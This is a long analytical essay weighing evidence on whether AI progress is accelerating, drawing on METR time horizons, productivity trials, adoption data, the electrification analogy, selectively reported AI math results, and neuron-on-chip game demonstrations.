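Real requests also fail for reasons that have little to do with their length. A researcher may describe the task badly, or a tool may be broken. Benchmark designers try to remove such problems, which can greatly shorten an agent's horizon at high success rates. For example, an agent with the October curve above has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If 15% of all requests were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall to two minutes. Naam raises his estimate for OpenAI to allow for such failures and says that the uncertainty hardly affects his conclusions.

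Changes in what researchers delegate could distort the trend in either direction. If half of an agent's tasks are monitoring (79% success) and half are serving software (25%), it succeeds 52% of the time. If researchers then give it three monitoring tasks for every serving software task, its success rate rises to 66% even though the agent hasn't improved. OpenAI warns that such shifts may explain part of the rise since March. But OpenAI also found in its September report that researchers were delegating more high-level work than before, which would hide some of the improvement if that work is harder. The classifier also decides whether a task succeeded, and that report's charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

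Naam is right that agents are much less reliable on researchers' actual requests than METR's chart might suggest. But 33 probably overstates the gap several times over, and his evidence of slow growth concerns the 80% standard. People who can check agents' work and accept frequent failures have seen agents improve quickly.

### Work that no program can mark

One reason for the gap is that automated tests can check whether code works but not whether anyone would want to use it. In August 2025, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a small set of real problems from open-source software projects. The model passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the problems, but none of its solutions was good enough to add to the project without further work. Some lacked tests or documentation, and others were hard to read and maintain.

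Newer models also have trouble with judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks that a program can check. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

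AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more realistic trial. A team led from Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their research questions, then gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original researchers reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When their own AI reviewers found faults, they added caveats instead of changing course, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but this doesn't affect the finding that the agents failed to use their time and money.

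AI agents may produce small improvements more cheaply than people can, but not large ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's first test of its "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an agent produces an improvement more cheaply than a person. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. People needed about $2,500 worth of work for each further 1%. Of six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real gains. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. That is a poor result for anyone hoping to automate research, though the newer models did better than the older ones.

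### Trials and surveys of programmers

The best-known evidence that AI disappoints in practice is a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, which is now mainly of historical interest. The trial involved 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

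The trial used early-2025 models and tested people who knew their code so well that they needed little help. The 95% interval was 2% to 39% slower, so the size of the effect was uncertain even for this group. Their mistaken belief about how AI affected their speed is the more lasting result, because it casts doubt on surveys in which people report how much AI has helped them.

METR ran a second trial from late 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because many programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. For example, if a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the rest, it saves her a quarter of her time. But if she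 withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers will find no benefit. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so such trials will become harder to run.

In METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, respondents reported a median gain from AI of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and three times in its speed. METR attributes the difference to people using AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but her project may not have needed one.

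The respondents thought AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around the time METR's first trial found that it slowed programmers down. Both results can be true, since the groups and measures differ, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution. Only about 2% of those METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see published work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

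If the answers are roughly right, the gains are large but not accelerating. The median rose 54%, from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 in March 2026, and respondents expected it to rise another 25%, to 2.5, by March 2027.

### Firms, profits and jobs

Writing more code does not necessarily produce more software that people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). In the model applied earlier to Anthropic's code, where output equals code output raised to the power s, 2.8 times as much code and 1.3 times as many releases imply an s of about a quarter. Most of the work of a release would then be something other than coding, perhaps testing and deciding what to build.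 Downloads also depend on how much new software people have time for, which AI does not increase.

Businesses show a similar lag between using AI and profiting from it. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. This measure is crude because a company whose gain grew from 1% of its profit to 10% would count the same in both years. Still, the unchanged share suggests that the additional users have not yet made money from AI.

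AI adoption is still low across the economy. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of US firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, six percentage points a year, the share would take nearly ten years to reach 80%. If adoption followed an S-curve with the same recent growth, it would take about seven. In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, James Pethokoukis, who writes on economic policy, argues that a new record for autonomy will not by itself persuade companies to hand over work to AI.

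The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs comes from young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The 19% is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If the peers' employment had grown by 10%, for example, theirs would have fallen by 11%. Higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom may also have hurt these occupations. The paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", far from the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs that Amodei predicted and Shumer repeated, although Amodei's deadline has not passed.

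In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus quotes a Wall Street Journal report that large employers are planning to hire again, and that some executives give AI's costs and limitations as a reason. Employers who regret cutting staff too early could still need fewer of them later.

AI companies' own revenue, by contrast, has grown quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These recent figures are uncertain, but even if they are a third too high, few companies of this size have grown so fast.

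Revenue is better evidence than benchmark scores that people find AI useful, because it comes from customers who chose to pay. But it doesn't show how much those customers gain. If businesses spend much more on AI and the share reporting higher profits stays flat, the spending may be an experiment that many of them will end. It may also have benefits that never appear in profits, for example if competing firms all become more efficient and pass the savings on to their customers. McKinsey's figures can't distinguish between these cases.

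### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, have turned this kind of evidence into a general theory. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three processes that move at different speeds: progress in AI methods, the making of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. A company can train a better model in months, but adoption can take years, for much the same reasons that Pavón gave in his reply to Shumer. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" even for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and mean by it that the effects arrive over decades and that people have time to shape them.

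Narayanan defended the theory in a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, reproduced in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said the theory holds unless there is a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause. Even then, he argues, no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everybody out of work. The exception is important because METR's report on Anthropic a few months later made faster self-improvement look more likely. If models improved enough to handle their own adoption, by connecting themselves to old software and training the staff, adoption could speed up too.

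Richard Hanania, a political commentator, makes the argument more simply by separating the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, and that this makes the lack of disruption, such as faster growth or job losses, more puzzling. When a critic pointed to the exponential trends in METR's time horizons and the ECI, Hanania replied that people who share his view prefer market indicators, and cited Naam's chart to show that such trends can mislead. But AI companies' revenue is also a market indicator, and it has grown faster than most forecasters expected.

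AI's contribution to the economy can grow quickly while still being too small to show up in growth statistics, so the absence of visible growth is less puzzling than Hanania suggests. Suppose AI contributes 0.1% of an economy's output and its contribution triples every year. It adds 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, which economists could easily miss, then 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third, nearly as much as a rich country's usual growth from all sources. For comparison, the combined reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic are less than 0.5% of US output, even counting sales abroad. Flat growth statistics are therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is improving, and they don't show that the tripling will continue either.

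The researcher's break-even point suggests another reason for the delay. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* argues that each use of a technology usually has a threshold at which adoption makes sense, after which productivity in that use rises quickly and soon levels off. The essay cites research by Fiszbein and colleagues on electrification and by Bartel on computer-controlled machines. The national figures would therefore depend on how many of these rises came at once.

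### The test of electrification

The delay can last decades, as it did with electricity. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882. According to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900. They passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast over the next decade.

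Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel and changed little else. The big gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and put up lighter, single-story buildings. But this meant abandoning factories that still worked, so many owners waited until the old ones wore out.

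Electricity eventually raised productivity, but the gains did not show up in the figures until close to 1920. An observer in 1900 who dismissed it because it had been "about to change everything" for eighteen years would have underestimated the technology, though he was right that it had not yet affected the figures. Someone who told factory workers in 1885 to prepare for upheaval within five years would have understood the technology but been wrong about the timing by a generation. People could make either mistake about AI, and Hanania's question risks the first while Shumer's warning risks the second.

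AI should spread faster than electric motors did, because businesses already have computers and internet connections, and an employee can try a new model the day it is released. The share of firms using AI has been rising by about six percentage points a year, whereas electric motors' share of factory power rose by a little over two points a year between 1900 and 1920. This comparison overstates AI's lead, however, because a firm counts as a user even if only one department uses a chatbot to draft letters, while the factory figure measured how much of the work electricity did.

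AI companies are probably the closest equivalent to the rebuilt factories of the 1920s. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. Attendance fell during 2026 at sessions that several OpenAI teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Yet Naam estimates that the 80% horizon at AI companies is still about 16 minutes. Slow institutions and old buildings can't easily explain that, so at least part of the delay elsewhere must come from the models themselves.

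## Personal testimony and striking demonstrations

Agents that fail at most long tasks can still have a few astonishing successes, and most people hear only about those. Someone who has never seen METR's chart may have read that AI rewrote half a million lines of code in eleven days, or that neurons in a dish played a video game. The more likely she was to hear a story like that anyway, the less it should change her view of how fast AI is progressing.

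### The likelihood ratio

The strength of an example as evidence of acceleration is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(example, if progress is accelerating) / P(example, if progress is steady)

She should multiply her earlier odds of acceleration by this ratio to get her new odds. If the ratio is 1, her odds stay the same, however impressive the example. Even when progress is steady, machines do something for the first time every few months, so an unprecedented feat isn't necessarily evidence of acceleration.

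Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of solving each hard problem of some kind if progress has been steady, and a 20% chance if progress has accelerated. A reader thinks steady and accelerated progress are equally likely. If someone names one problem in advance and the model solves it, the reader should raise her probability of acceleration from 50% to 80%, because that success is four times as likely if progress has accelerated.

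Now suppose a company tries a hundred such problems and announces one success without mentioning the rest. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, with steady progress and almost exactly 100% with acceleration. The ratio is 1.006, so her probability should rise from 50% to 50.1%, even if the company announces the same problem that moved her to 80% before.

| What she learns | Likelihood ratio | New probability of acceleration |
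|---|---|---|
| The model solved a problem named in advance | 4 | 80% |
| The model failed on a problem named in advance | 0.84 | 46% |
| The model solved at least one of 100 problems | 1.006 | 50.1% |
| The model solved exactly 15 of 100 | about 490 | 99.8% |
| The model solved exactly 8 of 100 | about 1/110 | 0.9% |

The figures in the last two rows are exaggerated because they are calculated as if success on one problem were independent of success on another. But they show how much information the company withholds when it announces only a success. The same hundred attempts could be strong evidence for or against acceleration, depending on the results it leaves out.

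### Claims about Erdős problems and an enzyme

In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed or suggested that GPT-5 had solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but The Decoder reports that the model had only found known solutions. Finding them is useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao thinks AI's most immediate value to his field is speeding up tedious tasks such as literature searches. But finding known solutions is not evidence that models had become better at solving problems.

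False alarms also make later true claims weaker evidence. Suppose the company in the example wrongly claims success on a tenth of the problems its model fails to solve. For a problem named in advance, the chance of an announcement is then 14.5% with steady progress (5% plus a tenth of 95%) and 28% with acceleration. An announcement is now only 1.9 times as likely with acceleration as with steady progress, down from 4 times.

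Independent checking can restore trust in such claims. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians, nine of whom signed a companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). One was Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems and, as Tech Jack Solutions notes, had been the main critic of the October claim.

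Even when a result is correct, AI may have contributed less to it than the announcement suggests. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a Copenhagen group said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have helped, as Anthropic said, but if those findings already contained most of the discovery, a steadily improving model could easily have supplied the rest.

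### Tests that count failures

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing the tasks first. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, a set of ten research problems they had solved themselves. The Sociable reports that in the team's own test, models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review. OpenAI then ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that all the models combined solved about eight but also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". Someone who saw only the successes would have overestimated how reliable the models were.

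Epoch AI similarly tested models on 68 open Erdős problems with a fixed budget and counted the failures. To detect acceleration this way, researchers would have to give at least three generations of models the same problems and budget, and drop any problem whose solution had been published in the meantime.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the translation took 11 days in May 2026. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once while Sumner supervised. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do it.

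He first spent three hours with Claude working out rules for the translation, then tried them on three files. Two other copies of Claude, which saw only the code and were told to look for faults, reviewed each new file. An early attempt to translate all the files failed within minutes because the agents were undoing one another's work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation then took about two days, and fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped it from compiling took about 12 hours. The agents spent most of the remaining time getting Bun's tests to pass.

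Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of the company's unreleased models, but readers don't have to rely on his word. He lists 19 bugs that the port introduced, all since fixed, and anyone can run the ported version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer, found the names of 563 Rust files in it and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

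Three engineer-years are about 6,000 working hours, and Bun consisted of 1,448 files, so the work averages about four hours per file. That is well within the 50% time horizon of 17 hours that METR estimated for Mythos Preview, a model of the same class. Taken as a single task, the job would be more than eight doublings beyond that horizon. It was harder than 1,448 separate tasks because the files depend on one another. But the agents had an exact specification in the old program and could find their mistakes with a test suite of more than a million checks, both of which are rare in software projects.

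The port is therefore excellent evidence that AI can now do this kind of work, but only weak evidence that progress has accelerated. Sumner says he would never have attempted it without AI, so it didn't save him three engineer-years.

### OpenAI's manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or roughly 6% of all those posed.

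Stating the number of attempts was an improvement. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented "a selection of ten results", and Willison pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, but it still hasn't. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some mathematicians also suspect the model came up with some of the questions itself. Such questions may be much easier than ones that experts had failed to answer.

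Checking is far from finished. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The number theorist Dongryul Kim, quoted in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), said in late November that one of the most important results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had made his work easier,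 but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

Even a Lean proof proves only the statement written in the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team found a mismatch between the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and the accompanying paper, although the team's leader thinks the code contains a solution.

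A company can also exaggerate what a correct proof achieves. In October, OpenAI said it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which it described as part of another Millennium Prize problem. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved. A proof can also achieve more than the company claimed. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that outside researchers found the solution to a harder problem inside one of OpenAI's proofs.

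These doubts hardly affect the main conclusion about ability. Even if a quarter of the results without Lean proofs were wrong, about 318 of the 372 would remain. The release is much weaker evidence of acceleration, because OpenAI has not published any earlier model's score on the same 4,000 problems.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a well-known conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean code, with an internal version of Claude. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann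 Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no human yet fully understands the proof and that the institute offering a $1 million prize for a solution hasn't decided whether to award it.

This problem was already famous before a model solved it, so nobody could have picked it because of that success, and it should count for more than any of the 372. How much more depends on how likely one thinks the proof was with steady progress. If someone would have given AI a 2% chance of proving the hypothesis by the end of 2026 with steady progress and 10% with acceleration, the proof was five times as likely with acceleration. If the first figure were 5%, it would be only twice as likely. It is easy to choose such numbers after the event. OpenAI says it put millions of dollars' worth of computing into the Millennium Prize problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times'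 *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A race like that can bring a famous result forward by years without making the models improve any faster.

### What insiders know and what they gain

The same ratio applies to testimony. An insider's statement is evidence of acceleration only to the extent that he would have been less likely to make it if progress were steady. Suppose an AI company's chief executive would say that progress is speeding up with a probability of 90% if it is and 60% if it isn't. His statement then has a ratio of 1.5. If an outside expert with less information would say the same with a probability of 60% if progress is speeding up and 10% if it isn't, the expert's statement has a ratio of 6. The executive may be sincere but enthusiastic about his work in either case.

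Insiders know things that outsiders don't, as METR's investigation of Anthropic's unreleased models confirmed. But they often own shares whose value rises with expectations of AI. Pavón points out that Shumer's company benefits from a sense of urgency, but accepts that this conflict of interest doesn't make him wrong. Pavón's other objection, which may be more serious, is that Shumer's evidence comes mainly from his own work, and a founder who tests AI tools for a living is a very unusual user. Even sincere reports can be wrong, like those of the programmers in METR's first trial who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

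Agreement among many insiders is also weaker evidence than it seems. If ten people give independent testimony, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is about 58. If all ten are reacting to the same internal model and the same conversations, it may be little more than 1.5.

Some people argue that warnings from inside an AI company deserve more trust than boasts because warnings can hurt the company. Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development invites regulation of his own products, and a company that delays a model loses sales. Individual employees can lose more. In September 2026, a researcher quit Anthropic over safety concerns, reportedly before his shares had vested. Someone who doubted his own warning would be unlikely to give up those shares.

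The case against is that a company's warnings can also advertise its products. Calling a model dangerously powerful may attract investors and customers. Strict rules may burden smaller rivals more than the company that asks for them. A statement that seems to go against the speaker's interest may also serve it. An Anthropic researcher was praising a competitor when he called OpenAI's October release "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history", but the praise also supports the high expectations on which both companies' valuations depend.

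A warning deserves some extra trust when the speaker gave something up to make it, but mainly as evidence of sincerity. The researcher who resigned probably believed what he said, but that doesn't make him a better forecaster. He was also warning about danger, and AI could be dangerous even if it progressed at a steady pace. A statement such as "our next model will be twice as fast at this task by March" is more useful than a general warning, because others can check it and the speaker loses credibility if it is wrong.

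### Karpathy's change of tone

Testimony from a sceptic who changes his mind avoids some of these problems. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, dismissed AI's output as "slop" in late October 2025 and thought artificial general intelligence was another decade away. In December, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that a "magnitude 9 earthquake" was rocking his profession. His remark is stronger evidence than the same words from an enthusiast, who would probably have said them in any month of that year.

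Such testimony is still only moderate evidence. People notice sceptics who change their minds more than those who, like Marcus, mostly don't. Karpathy's two statements also concern different things. Someone can believe both that programming has changed completely and that general intelligence is ten years away, and his December remark did not withdraw the earlier forecast.

What he experienced may not have been acceleration, either. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had thought AI was in a slump, attributes the change in programmers' opinions that December to Claude Opus 4.5. By METR's estimates, the 50% time horizon rose by a little over half a doubling in the three and a half months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which is close to the long-run pace since 2019. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a faster rise, but steady improvement could have produced the sudden change he felt if it took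 agents past the point where delegating work to them became worthwhile.

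## Living neurons on chips and animal–machine hybrids

The phrase "animal–neuron hybrid" covers several kinds of experiment. Since about 2000, researchers have used rat neurons to steer robots and simulated vehicles. More recently, they have grown human neurons on chips and connected them to video games, which can sound like another sign of how fast AI is moving. Others have grown human neurons inside animals. In 2022, for example, Sergiu Pașca's team at Stanford transplanted human brain tissue into newborn rats, where it connected to the rats' own brains. Pașca wanted to study brain disorders, so that experiment has no bearing on AI.

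Articles that explicitly cite such work as proof of AI's pace are hard to find. Most claim only that biological computing is advancing fast. Tangermann, in *Researchers Get Human Brain Cells Running Doom*, presents a demonstration by the Australian company Cortical Labs as a sign of how far the technology has come in four years. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* says the demonstration "could mark a genuine inflection point". Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play 'Doom'* reports that Cortical Labs took more than 18 months to get neurons to play Pong, while an independent developer got them to play Doom in about a week.

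A few pieces connect more closely to AI. Veja's *Computadores com neurônios humanos inauguram nova era da IA* announces a new era of AI in its headline, but adds that nobody has shown that such machines can replace data centres. StarTalk's *Synthetic Biological Intelligence with Brett Kagan* discusses whether artificial general intelligence could come from "wetware". Thompson (2026), in *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, describes HIVE, which is 15 linked Cortical Labs machines. Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, writes that HIVE could outperform conventional AI in certain tasks.

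### How the closed loop works

In all these systems, a computer sends signals to living cells, reads their response and lets it affect what they receive next. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a paper from Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, used a simple version in which a simulated creature looks for food on a six-by-six grid:

1. Biologists turn stem cells into neurons and grow them on a microelectrode array, a small plate whose electrodes can both stimulate cells and record from them.
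2. A program turns the state of the game into electrical pulses. If the smell of food is strongest to the left, the cells might receive 4 pulses a second. If it is strongest straight ahead, they receive 32, and if it is strongest to the right or behind, 60.
3. The electrodes record spikes, the brief electrical signals that neurons produce.
4. Software counts the spikes in three regions of the plate and compares each count with that region's usual activity. The most active region decides whether the creature moves forward, turns left or turns right.
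5. The program sends regular bursts of pulses after a good move and random pulses after a bad one. Then the cycle starts again.

Random pulses are not obviously a penalty for a neuron. Cortical Labs bases the method on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that neural systems act to make their surroundings predictable. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* gives a simpler explanation, that connections between neurons strengthen when the same patterns of activity recur. Random pulses don't produce consistent patterns, so the network keeps changing until its behaviour brings more regular input. In Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*, the computer scientist Steve Furber says researchers don't fully understand how the cells play or how they could know what is expected of them.

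### From the animat to Pong

| Year | Demonstration | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| About 2000 | Steve Potter's "animat", a simulated animal, followed by robots | Rat neurons |
| 2004 | Thomas DeMarse's flight simulator | About 25,000 rat neurons |
| 2008 | Kevin Warwick's wheeled robot | Roughly 100,000 rat neurons (estimates vary) |
| 2022 | DishBrain playing Pong | About 800,000 human or mouse cells |
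| 2026 | Cortical Labs' CL1 playing Doom | About 200,000 human neurons |

Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, dates the start of the field to Potter's work around 1999. DeMarse, who had worked with Potter, connected a dish of rat neurons to a simulated F-22 fighter, and the cells' activity helped keep the aircraft level. When Warwick's robot at the University of Reading came near a wall, its sensors stimulated neurons whose response steered the wheels, though the robot still sometimes hit the wall.

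DishBrain was a more careful experiment. Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* called it the first demonstration that brain cells in a dish can perform goal-directed tasks, but that claim overlooks the earlier flight simulator experiment. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs and his colleagues used eight electrodes to signal to the cells where the ball was relative to the paddle. If the paddle missed, the cells received random pulses. For comparison, the team ran the game with dishes that contained no cells, with cells that received no information about the game, and with cells that received silence or no feedback after a miss. The cultures with full feedback improved the most.

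Their improvement was small. Cognitive Wonderland gives approximate figures from the paper:

| Measure | Controls | Cultures after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Serves missed outright | 50–55% | 48–50% |
| Average hits per rally | 0.7–0.9 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Rallies of three or more hits | 4–10% | 10–12% |

These three results are nearly equivalent. If a paddle returns each ball with probability p, it misses 1 − p of serves, averages p/(1 − p) hits per rally and reaches three hits in p³ of rallies. If p is 51%, these are 49%, 1.04 and 13%, close to the values in the right-hand column. The cultures therefore went from returning a little under half of the balls to returning about half. Even at that rate, two or three rallies in every 70 would last five hits or more, which is enough for an impressive video.

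The paper's title, which claimed that the neurons "exhibit sentience", caused more argument than its results. Kagan's team defined sentience as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. In 2023, other neuroscientists objected in the same journal, *Neuron*, that most people take the word to mean a capacity for feeling, for which the experiment gave no evidence. The critics had the better case, since the team's definition might include a thermostat that adjusts to a household's habits. Kagan now speaks more cautiously, telling Scientific American that the system isn't "anything even as complex as an insect" and warning against assuming that the cells like playing.

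### Who learned to play Doom

In February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video of human neurons controlling the 1993 shooting game Doom. The neurons lived in a CL1, a machine the company sells that keeps the cells alive and connects them to ordinary software. PC Gamer's *A petri dish of human neurons has learned to play Doom* quotes Kagan saying in the video that they play like "a beginner who's never seen a computer". They can find enemies and shoot, but their character dies a lot. Bild's *Scientists Taught 200,000 Human Neurons How to Play Doom* adds that the system mainly aims and shoots and can't fully play the game.

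Sean Cole, the independent developer who connected the cells to Doom, gave software a much larger role than it had in the Pong experiment, where fixed rules turned the ball's position into pulses and spikes into paddle movements. Cole's project documentation, DOOM Neuron, describes two artificial neural networks, an encoder that chooses the pulses and a decoder that turns spikes into moves. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains both to earn more reward in the game. The networks and their training run on a separate computer. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quotes a note in Cole's code that the CL1 "performs NO computation".

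The software could therefore improve without the cells learning anything. The decoder might, for example, ignore the spikes and settle on moves that usually work. Cole himself warned that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it starts to play the game itself. For the video he used a simple decoder whose choices depended on the spikes. He also wrote controls that replace the spikes with zeros or random numbers, and he reports that the system learned nothing under these controls.

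The other possibility is that the encoder uses the cells as a game controller. Suppose that stimulating one group of electrodes usually makes the "turn left" region fire. The encoder can discover this by trial and error and stimulate those electrodes whenever turning left would help. Cognitive Wonderland points out that the encoder had eight channels into the cells and the game needed only seven actions, so the cells may have been little more than an unreliable controller. Cole's controls can't exclude this, because replacing the spikes with zeros would stop the encoder from playing whether or not the cells had learned anything.

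Buntz ran Cole's code 451 times on a powerful graphics chip, using software in place of living neurons. The system passed a modest score in 27% of episodes when the simulated signal was intact, 7% when random numbers replaced it and 8% when zeros did. It never killed an enemy. Buntz concludes that the decoder does use its input, but that only a test with living neurons could show whether they learn. The gap between 27% and 7% appeared without any neurons, so a similar gap in Cole's controls would not prove that living neurons had learned.

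The best evidence that the cells learned is the project's statement that rewards kept rising after Cole froze the encoder. This would rule out the keyboard explanation for that part of the improvement. But the documentation includes no figures and doesn't specify whether he froze the decoder too. If he didn't, the decoder could have been getting better at reading unchanged cells.

The obvious test is to have the same algorithm play Doom without the neurons. Scientific American reports that the hybrid did better than the algorithm alone, but gives no data. Cognitive Wonderland found no sign of such a test or of a peer-reviewed paper on the project, and suspects that the algorithm would do better without the cells. The demonstration shows that a program can pass information about Doom through living neurons and get usable moves back, but how much the neurons learned, if anything, is unknown.

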